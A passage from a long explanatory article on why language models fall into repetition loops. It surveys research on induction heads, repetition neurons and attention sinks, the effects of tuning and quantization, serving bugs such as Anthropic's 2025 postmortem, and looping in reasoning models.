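Attention can also explain why the probability rises with each copy. A head's attention weights add up to one. Suppose a head gives each matching position 50 times as much weight as any other position, and there are 200 other positions. One earlier copy then receives 50/250, or 20%, of the attention. Two copies receive 100/300, or 33%, and ten receive 500/700, or 71%. The share keeps rising but by less each time, like the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured. This calculation assumes that the head attends equally to every copy, which not all heads do. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. One induction head favoured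 the most recent copy, while another spread its attention about equally over all of them.

Copying also competes with what the model learned in training. In Wang and Sato's simplified transformer, the logit of a candidate token v after the current token q is:

logit(v) = copying term + log p(v | q)

Here p(v | q) is how often v followed q in the training data. Suppose one word followed q half the time and another followed it once in a thousand times. The logarithms of these frequencies are −0.69 and −6.91, so the rarer word becomes the top choice only if its copying term is more than 6.2 higher than the common word's. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that repetition raised a sentence's probability faster when the sentence was more probable initially.

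Copying is useful because patterns recur in prompts and ordinary texts. If a prompt lists "carrot: vegetable" and "pear: fruit" and later asks for "carrot:", an induction head can supply the answer. Learning from examples in the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning. In 2022, researchers proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* notes that later work found other components matter more for various tasks.

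*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also removes the incentive to copy during training, by excluding from the loss every token that completes an n-gram already in the context. The resulting models' ability to repeat random sequences dropped by 66% and 89%. Like repetition dropout, this is causal evidence that models learn to copy from repetition in their training text.

### Neurons that respond to loops

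Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity changes when a loop begins. They studied Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 looping texts from each. A text qualified if the same 10 tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and the loop began at the second occurrence. For each neuron n, they calculated:

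Δₙ = average activity in the 30 tokens after the loop begins − average activity in the 30 tokens before

Few neurons had a high Δ, and the activity of the top ones kept increasing as the loop continued. The last layer contained the most repetition neurons in all four models, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggested that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer produce it, but a neuron's position doesn't establish its function.

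They then took 100 new looping texts from each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. Perplexity changed little. The neurons therefore help cause some loops, but most loops continued without them.

To test the reverse, Hiraoka and Inui added 1 to the activity of the same neurons in texts that had not looped. This caused more texts to loop than activating random neurons did, though random activation also caused many loops. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence normally and then began repeating sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context in general, not just repeating the next word.

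They also compared the layers containing repetition neurons with those containing induction heads. In Gemma-2B, the two distributions shared two peaks, although the largest peak was in layer 14 of 18 for induction heads and in layer 18 for neurons. Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no strong alignment. Some early peaks in these models matched heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token after it. These comparisons are correlational, so even a perfect match would not show that the heads activate the neurons.

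### Features that combine many neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity x as a sum of simpler patterns called features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) Wᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features describe any given token.

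In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues used existing autoencoders to look for repetition features in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first gave each model eight prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson" as the next word. The middle and final layers contributed most, which matches the location of the repetition neurons.

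Within those layers, they increased the activity of features one at a time by adding a multiple of Wᵢ to the layer's activity. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting text scored above a threshold for repetition, so the finding that activating these features causes repetition is partly true by definition. Deactivating the features is the better test, and Yao and colleagues report that this reduced repetition without harming the models' performance. However, they chose the layers using prompts that repeated a single word, so the search may have missed features that matter only for longer loops.

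### What it costs to switch off copying

If the same parts support both loops and in-context learning, removing them could do more harm than good. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, mainly on LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons and 1,024 attention heads. They repeated parts of the study on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

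Doan and colleagues had the model decide whether a short sequence followed a pattern, using ten labelled examples in the prompt. In one task, XHXH had a pattern and ZEWF did not. The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn what each one meant from the examples. The researchers switched off either 250 repetition neurons in one group of layers or the 31 heads that scored highest on a test for induction heads. The table shows how many percentage points this lowered recall, which is the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly.

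| Task | Middle-layer neurons | Late-layer neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, such as XHXH | 3.8 | 43.4 | 76.7 |
| Recursion, such as VDDD | 2.2 | 55.9 | 77.1 |
| Centre-embedding, such as XBVBX | 7.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Fruit followed by animal | 1.5 | 38.0 | 53.1 |
| Vegetable followed by vehicle | 5.2 | 59.3 | 63.2 |

Switching off the late neurons and the induction heads together reduced recall by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks, while switching off random neurons and heads had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that both groups help the model recognize patterns. Some of the drop may reflect a shift towards answering that there is no pattern, because recall on sequences without a pattern rose by 3 to 38 points when the induction heads were off.

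Doan and colleagues concluded that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which produce the repetition. The joint test doesn't establish this order. If the neurons could act only after a signal from the heads, switching off the heads alone would do as much damage as switching off both. Switching off both did more damage, which could mean that the two groups work partly in parallel, or that switching off 31 heads left others that could still send the signal.

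In 100 texts where the model had looped under greedy decoding, switching off the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%, and switching off the induction heads reduced it sharply. Switching off random heads also reduced repetition somewhat. Switching off more than the top 3% of induction heads made repetition increase again.

Switching off the middle-layer neurons was a compromise that reduced loops while barely affecting in-context learning or translation into English. Without examples in the prompt, switching off the late neurons lowered BLEU by 12.0 points for Czech, 6.7 for German and 5.8 for Chinese, while switching off the middle ones changed it by less than a point for each language. The middle layers are therefore a better target, although Hiraoka and Inui's results suggest that repetition neurons cause only a minority of loops.

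### Do induction heads take over?

The effect of induction heads may depend on the model and on how much of the copying system remains. A post on the LessWrong forum reports that ablating induction heads, or switching them off, increased local repetition in GPT-2 small and medium. Overall entropy also rose, meaning the models' predictions became less certain on average even as they repeated more. Without the heads, these small models may have had to rely on simpler ways of predicting the next word. That could also explain why repetition returned in LLaMA-3.1-8B when Doan and colleagues removed too many heads.

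Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the stronger claim that induction heads cause loops by overwhelming the contributions of all other attention heads. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually wrote more copies than requested, and the excess grew sharply with the number requested. But with rare tokens, they often stopped too early.

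To find the induction heads, Wang and colleagues gave each model a random sequence that contained a pair of tokens and ended with the first token of that pair, so that copying would produce the second. They then replaced the earlier copy of the second token with a random one, and restored the original activity of one head at a time. Each head's score was:

I = (restored logit − corrupted logit) / (original logit − corrupted logit)

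If the correct token has a logit of 8 with the original sequence and 2 with the corrupted one, and restoring a head raises the second logit to 5, that head's score is 0.5. Wang and colleagues classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads and called them "toxic" when they accounted for at least 65% of the total score of all heads.

This kind of test can show that a head helps with copying, but the theory built on it is weak. The researchers chose the heads for their high scores, so those heads were likely to have a large share of the total. According to the theory, toxicity, once it starts, persists or grows on average, and the entropy of the next-token distribution then falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. This can't continue, because entropy can't fall below zero. The first author withdrew the paper in December 2025, but *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*,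 a 2026 survey, still presents the theory as an explanation of loops.

### Two routes into a loop

A model that continues a repetition already in its prompt may not use the same mechanism as one that starts to loop after an ordinary sentence. Mahaut and Franzon compared the two cases in Pythia-1.4b. They used the ordinary sentences from their cycle-length measurements and added prompts that already contained a repeated sequence. The model continued the repetition in all of the added prompts.

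With repeated prompts, a small set of attention heads did most of the copying, and these heads became more specialized over the course of training. The model's confidence was low at first and rose noticeably around the second copy. With ordinary prompts, loops appeared much earlier in training, involved no clearly defined set of heads, and had high token probabilities from the first few cycles. The model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on this when it can't retrieve anything relevant from its context. *Circular Reasoning* describes a distinct, V-shaped attention pattern for loops in reasoning models.

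Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. Mahaut and Franzon added several copies of a loop to the prompt and then continued with nucleus sampling. When the original prompt was repetitive, the model usually kept repeating the same phrase, even with a high p. After ordinary prompts, it repeated about as often, but the phrase changed more. If this difference holds generally, blocking the phrase in a loop that the model started on its own may lead it to repeat another phrase instead.

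The separation was much weaker in Pythia-70m, which relied on the same two heads in both cases. Pythia-6.9b showed some signs of the same difference as Pythia-1.4b, but the researchers ran it at lower numerical precision and on fewer texts to save memory, so the result is less certain. The evidence from attention patterns is also correlational.

The two mechanisms may work together, with a fallback producing the first repeat and induction heads then copying it. Mahaut and Franzon found that confidence and head activity became more similar in later cycles. This would explain why switching off induction heads reduced loops in Doan and colleagues' experiment, even though the model had started those loops on its own.

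Training experiments support the idea that repetition can appear before a model develops a good copying circuit. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* studies small transformers early in training, when their loss barely improves. During this plateau, the models produced strongly repetitive output, and their vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel, like the crowded vectors in the smaller GPT-2 models. The models were also slow to learn where to attend. Intervening directly on attention changed the severity of both the repetition and the near-parallel vectors, which is causal evidence that attention affects them. Both also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, but finished models may loop for different reasons.

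### When a model can't keep repeating

Models can also fail in the opposite way, when they are asked to keep repeating a single word but stop and write unrelated text instead. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) links this failure to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content justifies. The sink is usually the first token in the context.

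A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The head can put the spare weight on the first token, whose vector adds little to the result. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as a stable way to do nothing, which may prevent a network from mixing too much information from different tokens. In models built like Llama 2, the sink forms gradually over more than 10,000 training steps.

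Yona and colleagues traced the sink to two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and certain neurons then greatly amplify its vector. Repetition can interfere with the first step because attention takes a weighted average of the tokens it covers, and at the first position there is only one. After a 10-token instruction and 990 copies of one word, a head that attends equally to every position gets 99% of its average from that word, so its output is almost the same as if the word stood alone at the beginning. The network can then treat later copies like the first token and amplify their vectors too.

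The researchers used this explanation to design a correction to the mechanism. The correction largely restored the models' ability to repeat a word without reducing their overall performance, which is good causal evidence for the explanation. They also found that sequences of similar tokens can trigger the failure, even without exact repetition. A looping sentence usually contains a wider mix of words, so its average is less likely to resemble a single first token. This may be why a model can fail to repeat one word on request but repeat a whole sentence until it reaches its length limit.

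## 2023 to 2026: the effect of model size, instruction tuning and quantization

Holtzman and colleagues inferred in 2019 that larger models with the same training objective were unlikely to stop repeating themselves. Li and colleagues checked this on Meta's OPT models in their 2023 study of repetition in training data. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate word pairs dropped sharply as model size rose to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases reduced it less and less. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily, so the prediction held for OPT.

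ChatGPT, by contrast, rarely looped by then. But it had also gone through instruction tuning, so its size can't take all the credit.

### What a model writes when it runs out of facts

A model that loops less must do something else when it runs out of correct answers. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the start of a numbered list. The rings have only five colours. After listing them, a model can repeat one, add a wrong one, or stop.

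Ivgi and colleagues gave the models four tasks:

- 95 handwritten questions, each with a short list of well-known answers
- 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia
- list questions about invented people, which have no correct answers
- biographies of 125 people at five levels of fame

The experiments used the base models Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with instruction-tuned versions, mostly with greedy decoding. Each item was classified as either correct or invented when it first appeared, and as repeated after that.

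Larger Pythia models repeated fewer items and invented more. When the question was about a nonexistent person, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself early in training, and later gave more correct answers and more false ones. Instruction-tuned models also repeated less and invented more than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because after tuning it often stopped early or changed the subject.

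Part of this result follows from the fixed length of the list. If a model knows five answers and writes 25 items, it must invent an item for every repetition it avoids. Ivgi and colleagues therefore removed the number 25 from the prompt. Repeated items still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as Pythia models grew, while invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. But these base models rarely stopped when they ran out of answers, so avoiding a repetition still usually meant inventing an item.

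Ivgi and colleagues use the term "degenerate text" more narrowly than Holtzman and colleagues do. They apply it to text that rephrases earlier statements or follows a fixed pattern, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter, and they place it between exact repetition and invention. They argue that all three are fallbacks for a model that lacks knowledge, and that stronger models use the more complex ones.

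Within a single list, the order was reversed, with models usually giving correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. This order was far from random (p < 10⁻⁸), but that is weak evidence because an item can't count as a repeat until it has already appeared. The biographies are better evidence. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens almost never scored below 0.6 on distinct-1, whereas text from weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

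When sampled at higher temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated less but invented more facts and gave fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while full sampling misses it almost half the time. Sampling therefore partly replaces repetition, which readers notice at once, with invented facts, which they may miss. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models tested also invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

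### Why tuning reduces loops but can make answers more alike

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three sets of instructions and answers: the public Alpaca dataset, a set they built from Wikipedia text, and a combination of the two.

| Further training | Duplicate pairs in training data | Duplicate pairs in output | Duplicate 4-grams in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% | 38.52% |
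| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% | 8.93% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67% | 41.63% | 32.29% |
| Wikipedia | 10.31% | 54.10% | 36.80% |

The Wikipedia set barely helped, so the instruction format alone doesn't prevent repetition. The results are consistent with models learning repetition from their training data, although the sets also differ in subject and style. Learning when to stop may also help. Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more likely to produce the end token, and a shorter answer has less room for a loop.

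Many developers then train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. They use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best solution gives each answer y this probability:

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model has only four possible responses to a request for a metaphor about time, and β is 1:

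| Response | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repetition loop | 0.400 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Time is a river | 0.200 | 3 | 0.545 |
| Time is a thief | 0.200 | 2 | 0.200 |
| Time is a moth | 0.200 | 2 | 0.200 |

Training nearly eliminates the loop, but the chance that two responses both compare time to a river rises from 4% to 30%. The reward applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving everyone the same good answer. Cao and colleagues also found a loss of diversity after instruction tuning.

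If raters at different companies have similar tastes, their models may also become more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts. It reports that individual models often gave similar answers to the same prompt, and that different models sometimes produced the same long passages word for word. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters.

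Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They re-examined the metaphors with several methods, including labelling what each response compared time to, and none supported the two clusters. They also object that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Two metaphors about time will always resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

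*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that the remedy for similar answers must come from training, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Showing that tuning caused the similarity among finished models requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

### How rounding changes a text

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, use a common method that turns each weight w into a whole number, or code, of N bits:

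code = round(w / s) + z, limited to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1

restored weight = s × (code − z)

Each group of 128 weights shares a scale s and an offset z. With N = 2 bits, s = 0.1 and z = 1, a restored weight can only be −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2. A weight of 0.04 becomes 0, and one of 0.06 becomes 0.1. Four bits would allow 16 values instead of four.

These errors shift the logits slightly, which matters most when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If "so" has a logit of 5.00 and "but" has 4.95, an error that raises "but" by 0.1 makes greedy decoding choose it instead. The same error would change nothing if the logits were 5 and 2. But long texts contain many close choices. If rounding flips one token in 200 on average, the chance that a 1,000-token answer stays the same is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

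When a model picks a different token, the new token isn't necessarily worse. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran one unmodified model with greedy decoding on two machines. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens only because the machines added numbers in a different order.

Severe rounding also makes every later prediction less reliable, which is the more serious problem. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a stronger form of exposure bias, in which rounding errors add to the effect of unfamiliar contexts.

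### Loop rates at different precisions

Moderate quantization can leave answers about as good as before. Kaplan had another language model rate answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B was equivalent to the original to within 0.3 points. The 3-bit version scored 0.7 points lower than the original, and a Llama model quantized with the same 3-bit method scored 1.8 points lower. Both repetition and factual errors lowered the ratings, so the scores don't measure how often the models looped. The 4-bit and 3-bit versions also used different quantization methods, so the number of bits may not explain the whole difference.

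Loops can become much more common at very low precision. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B at 16 bits and at 2.79 bits on 200 problems from each of two tests, and counted answers whose closing words repeated an 8-token sequence.

| Test | 16 bits | 2.79 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 12% | 70% |

The figure of 2.79 bits is an average, with half the groups of weights at 4 bits and half at 1.58. Simple rounding at this level left the model unable to solve any problems, so Chen and colleagues first retrained it to match a full-precision model on fixed texts. The loop rates in the table were measured after this retraining. They then trained the quantized model further on solutions it wrote itself, with a full-precision model scoring each token and a checker rewarding correct answers. The loop rate on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 70% to 17%,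 and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the 16-bit model's 27.2%.

This is good evidence that training on a model's own output can repair much of the damage. It doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the 16-bit model didn't get the extra training, which might have reduced its looping too.

Zheng and colleagues measured repetition at different points in the answers of a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B. Before further training, repeated tokens made up 6.7% of roughly the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1% of the text beyond about 8,000. This is consistent with errors building up, but looping answers are also more likely to reach 8,000 tokens. After the model was trained on its own output for 100 steps, repetition was about 1% throughout.

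Severe quantization can make a model slower. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues tested 2-bit versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026). Each token took less time to generate, but in one group of tests the average length of the reasoning grew from 1,792 to 12,222 tokens. Overall, the 2-bit models ran at less than a quarter of the 16-bit models' speed on those tests. A limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens would have hidden much of this slowdown.

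The smaller model lost far more accuracy than the larger one. On MATH-500, the smaller model fell from 92.4% to 17.2%, while the larger model fell from 93.0% to 65.0%. Some loops began before the model found an answer, and others began afterward, when the model kept checking its answer instead of finishing.

Alimaskina and colleagues stopped generation when a 20-token sequence occurred four times within the last 1,024 tokens. If the model had already given an answer, they kept that answer, and otherwise they reran the model at 16 bits. This raised the smaller model's accuracy to 74.2%, although in the worst cases most of the improvement came from the 16-bit reruns.

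Not every 2-bit model loops. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested Ornith-1.5-122B, a large model whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. It compared versions with all the experts to one that kept only a quarter of them:

| Version | Problems solved | Reached the token limit | Looping at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts, 4 bits | 110 | 8 | 0 |
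| All experts, 2 bits | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| A quarter of the experts, 2 bits | 71 | 44 | 44 |

Quantization alone added no loops in this comparison. No 4-bit version with fewer experts was tested, so the loops could come from removing experts alone or from combining removal with quantization.

Rounding can also affect numbers that a model computes while it writes. Some newer models replace part of their attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that they update at every token. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) stored this state at 16 bits instead of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B. On 150 problems, the 16-bit version reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens and the 32-bit version did not. With four times the limit, 108 of these 16-bit answers finished, and 40 of the other 42 were exact loops. For another model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, 30 of 31 such answers finished. The same kind of rounding can therefore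 cause loops in one model but only longer reasoning in another.

Loop rates don't always rise as precision falls. *Low-Bit GDN Recurrent-State Quantization* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model and found repetition in 3.65% of outputs with a 32-bit recurrent state, 7.70% with simple 6-bit rounding and none with simple 4-bit rounding. But the outputs with simple 4-bit rounding were about an eighth as long as the 32-bit ones, and more of them lacked a final answer (11.62% against 7.54%). A more elaborate 4-bit method produced longer outputs, and 9.97% of them contained repetition.

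None of these experiments compares 4-bit with 6-bit weights, although many people who run models at home choose between the two. One user wrote in an online discussion that Qwen3.6-27B repeated itself much less at 6 bits than at 4. This is only an anecdote, since the user gave no counts, prompts or settings.

### Faults that look like degeneration

Some loops and gibberish come from the software around a model. Developers train chat models with special markers that show where each message starts and ends, and a chat template adds these markers to a conversation. If a program uses the wrong template, the model receives a format that was rare or absent in its training data, and its answers may ramble or repeat. If the program doesn't stop at the marker that ends an answer, generation continues past the end of the answer. The model may then write the user's next message, reply to it, and continue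 until it reaches the token limit. A repetition penalty might hide these faults, but correcting the template or the stopping rule fixes them.

A faulty model file can have similar effects. Ivgi and colleagues excluded Llama 2 13B from their study because the copy they downloaded performed extremely badly, and they suspected that someone had uploaded the wrong weights. Including it could have made a file error look like an effect of model size.

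The most detailed first-hand account comes from the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.
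- In late August, a change to the sampling code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Losing the top token can make the output much worse. In the earlier "Once upon a" example, "time" has a probability of 0.92. Removing it raises the probability of "midnight" from 0.04 to 0.50, and that of the ungrammatical "the" from 0.005 to about 0.06. The error would come from the sampler's list of candidate tokens, since the model's own probabilities would be sound.

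The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic admits that its tests missed the decline in quality that users reported, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". The company rolled back the faulty changes, switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, and added tests for unexpected characters.

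Much less is known about a similar failure in August 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok began sending users gibberish. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report about a user who asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, answers often started normally before becoming incoherent. The problem seemed to affect the website but not the mobile apps, and reports had stopped by that Friday.

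A fault limited to the website would suggest a problem with the software or servers behind it rather than the model's weights, but xAI published no technical explanation. The only explanation was a post on X by Grok, which attributed the fault to a "rare temporary generation glitch". That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't normally inspect the servers that run it.

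## 2025 and 2026: loops in reasoning models

Chat models had largely stopped looping, but the problem returned with reasoning models. A reasoning model learns from long chains of thought that often restate the question, recheck a result, or drop an approach and start over. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, by Charilaos Pipis and colleagues, argues that returning to earlier points in this way makes it easy for a loop to begin. The chains can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, which gives a loop more chances to start, and a model that gets stuck before it finds the answer never gives one.

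Many of these returns achieve little even when they don't turn into loops. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which models spent much of their reasoning on checks that rarely caught an error. Suppressing the checks cut token use by 20.3%. Loops also occur outside mathematics. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests models on images and video, quotes GLM-4.1V-Thinking's reasoning about a person placing shapes on a table. After a few sentences, the model only repeats that the person places another triangle next to the circle and the triangle.

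### Loop rates on contest problems

In December 2025, Pipis and colleagues published tests of nine open reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They used the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 and sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. Several of the models were distilled, meaning they were small "student" models trained on chains of thought generated by a larger "teacher". QwQ-32B was the teacher for the OpenThinker3 models.

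| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models looped less within each family, and every model looped less at higher temperatures. The ordinary version of Phi-4, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, looped very little. The extra reinforcement learning in Phi-4-reasoning-plus made almost no difference to looping.

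A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%, so most of the student's loops must come from what it failed to learn. This is a strong argument about why the two models differ, but it doesn't explain why the teacher loops at all.

Models also looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest third. The Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more often on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end, and they found the answer more often when the problem was easy.

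### When the correct step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues give a simple account of how a failure to learn can cause a loop. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training data contain a restatement of the problem with probability p = 0.3 and the correct next step with probability 0.7. Restating is easy to learn, but the correct step varies from problem to problem, and the student model can't tell which of n = 5 candidate steps fits the current problem.

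The student must therefore use the same probabilities for all five kinds of problem. Let q₀ be the probability it gives to restating and qᵢ the probability it gives to candidate i. If the five kinds are equally common, its average training loss is:

loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ

At the lowest loss, moving a little probability from one step to another can't bring any improvement. This requires p/q₀ to equal ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ for every i. Since the probabilities add up to one, the solution is:

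q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

Restating the problem keeps its probability of 0.3, while the five candidates for the correct step split the remaining 0.7 and get 0.14 each. Greedy decoding therefore restates the problem, returns to the same point and restates it again, even though the correct step follows 70% of the time in the training data. The same would happen with three candidates, since each would get 0.23. This happens because the student averages over cases it can't tell apart. Pipis and colleagues call it risk aversion, although it doesn't require the student to weigh risks.

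The proposition compares whole steps, whereas greedy decoding picks one token at a time. If all five candidates began with "So", that token would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would pick it. The account therefore works best when the candidate steps begin with different tokens.

Pipis and colleagues found a case that fits this in the contest problem about pairing letters into words. They cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. This is only one problem, and the researchers don't claim to have listed every step the models could have taken.

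### A test on small graphs

Pipis and colleagues tested this account by training a transformer with about 85 million parameters on a puzzle in which they could count every step. In the puzzle, a start point leads to a hub, and five separate four-step paths lead from the hub to five end points. The model reads a list of the links, with new labels in every puzzle, and must write a route to one named end point. In the training routes, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

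The only hard choice is at the hub, where the model has to trace a path back from the goal to see which link is right. Everywhere else there is only one way forward. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal, but the trained model often alternated between the start and the hub. Only 5.48% of its greedy routes reached the goal, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the paths were two steps long, the model learned the choice at the hub, hardly ever looped and was almost always right.

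Pipis and colleagues also tested how self-reinforcement might arise. In one version, 0.1% of the training routes only circled between the start and the hub. With these routes included, the probability of jumping back climbed towards one as a loop continued. In the same setting without them, it stayed roughly constant. Xu and colleagues had ruled out imitation as the cause of self-reinforcement because repeated sentences are rare in Wikipedia. The graph result weakens that argument, since very few looping examples were enough to produce self-reinforcement.

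These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, Pipis and colleagues had mishandled the filler tokens used in training, so they retrained the affected models. Some details changed, but the main conclusions didn't. The error had not affected the tests on contest problems.

### Small errors that persist

Loops can also start when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training routes followed one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end and returned to the hub if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and the path with the highest probability on one visit to the hub tended to have the highest on the next.

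Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked option, even when its lead is small. The model took its top-ranked path an average of 11.84 times per puzzle and reached the goal in only 44.43% of puzzles. The second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same on 60.29% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% if the ranking were random each time. The repetition therefore can't be due only to any tendency to repeat a path the model has just taken.

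These loops disappeared when the model was trained on routes that lowered the probability of each path already tried by 0.1. Under greedy decoding, it then never repeated a path and solved every puzzle. This suggests that chains of thought used for training should favour new approaches after a failure, but Pipis and colleagues didn't test this idea on a real reasoning model.

The paper's nearest real example is a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. When QwQ-32B continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five attempts. OpenThinker3-1.5B eventually got out of the loop too, but then entered a second one. When QwQ-32B continued from there, it got stuck in all five attempts. A model can therefore get stuck when it continues from a confused context,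 even if it would have avoided the confusion itself.

### Why a higher temperature leaves answers too long

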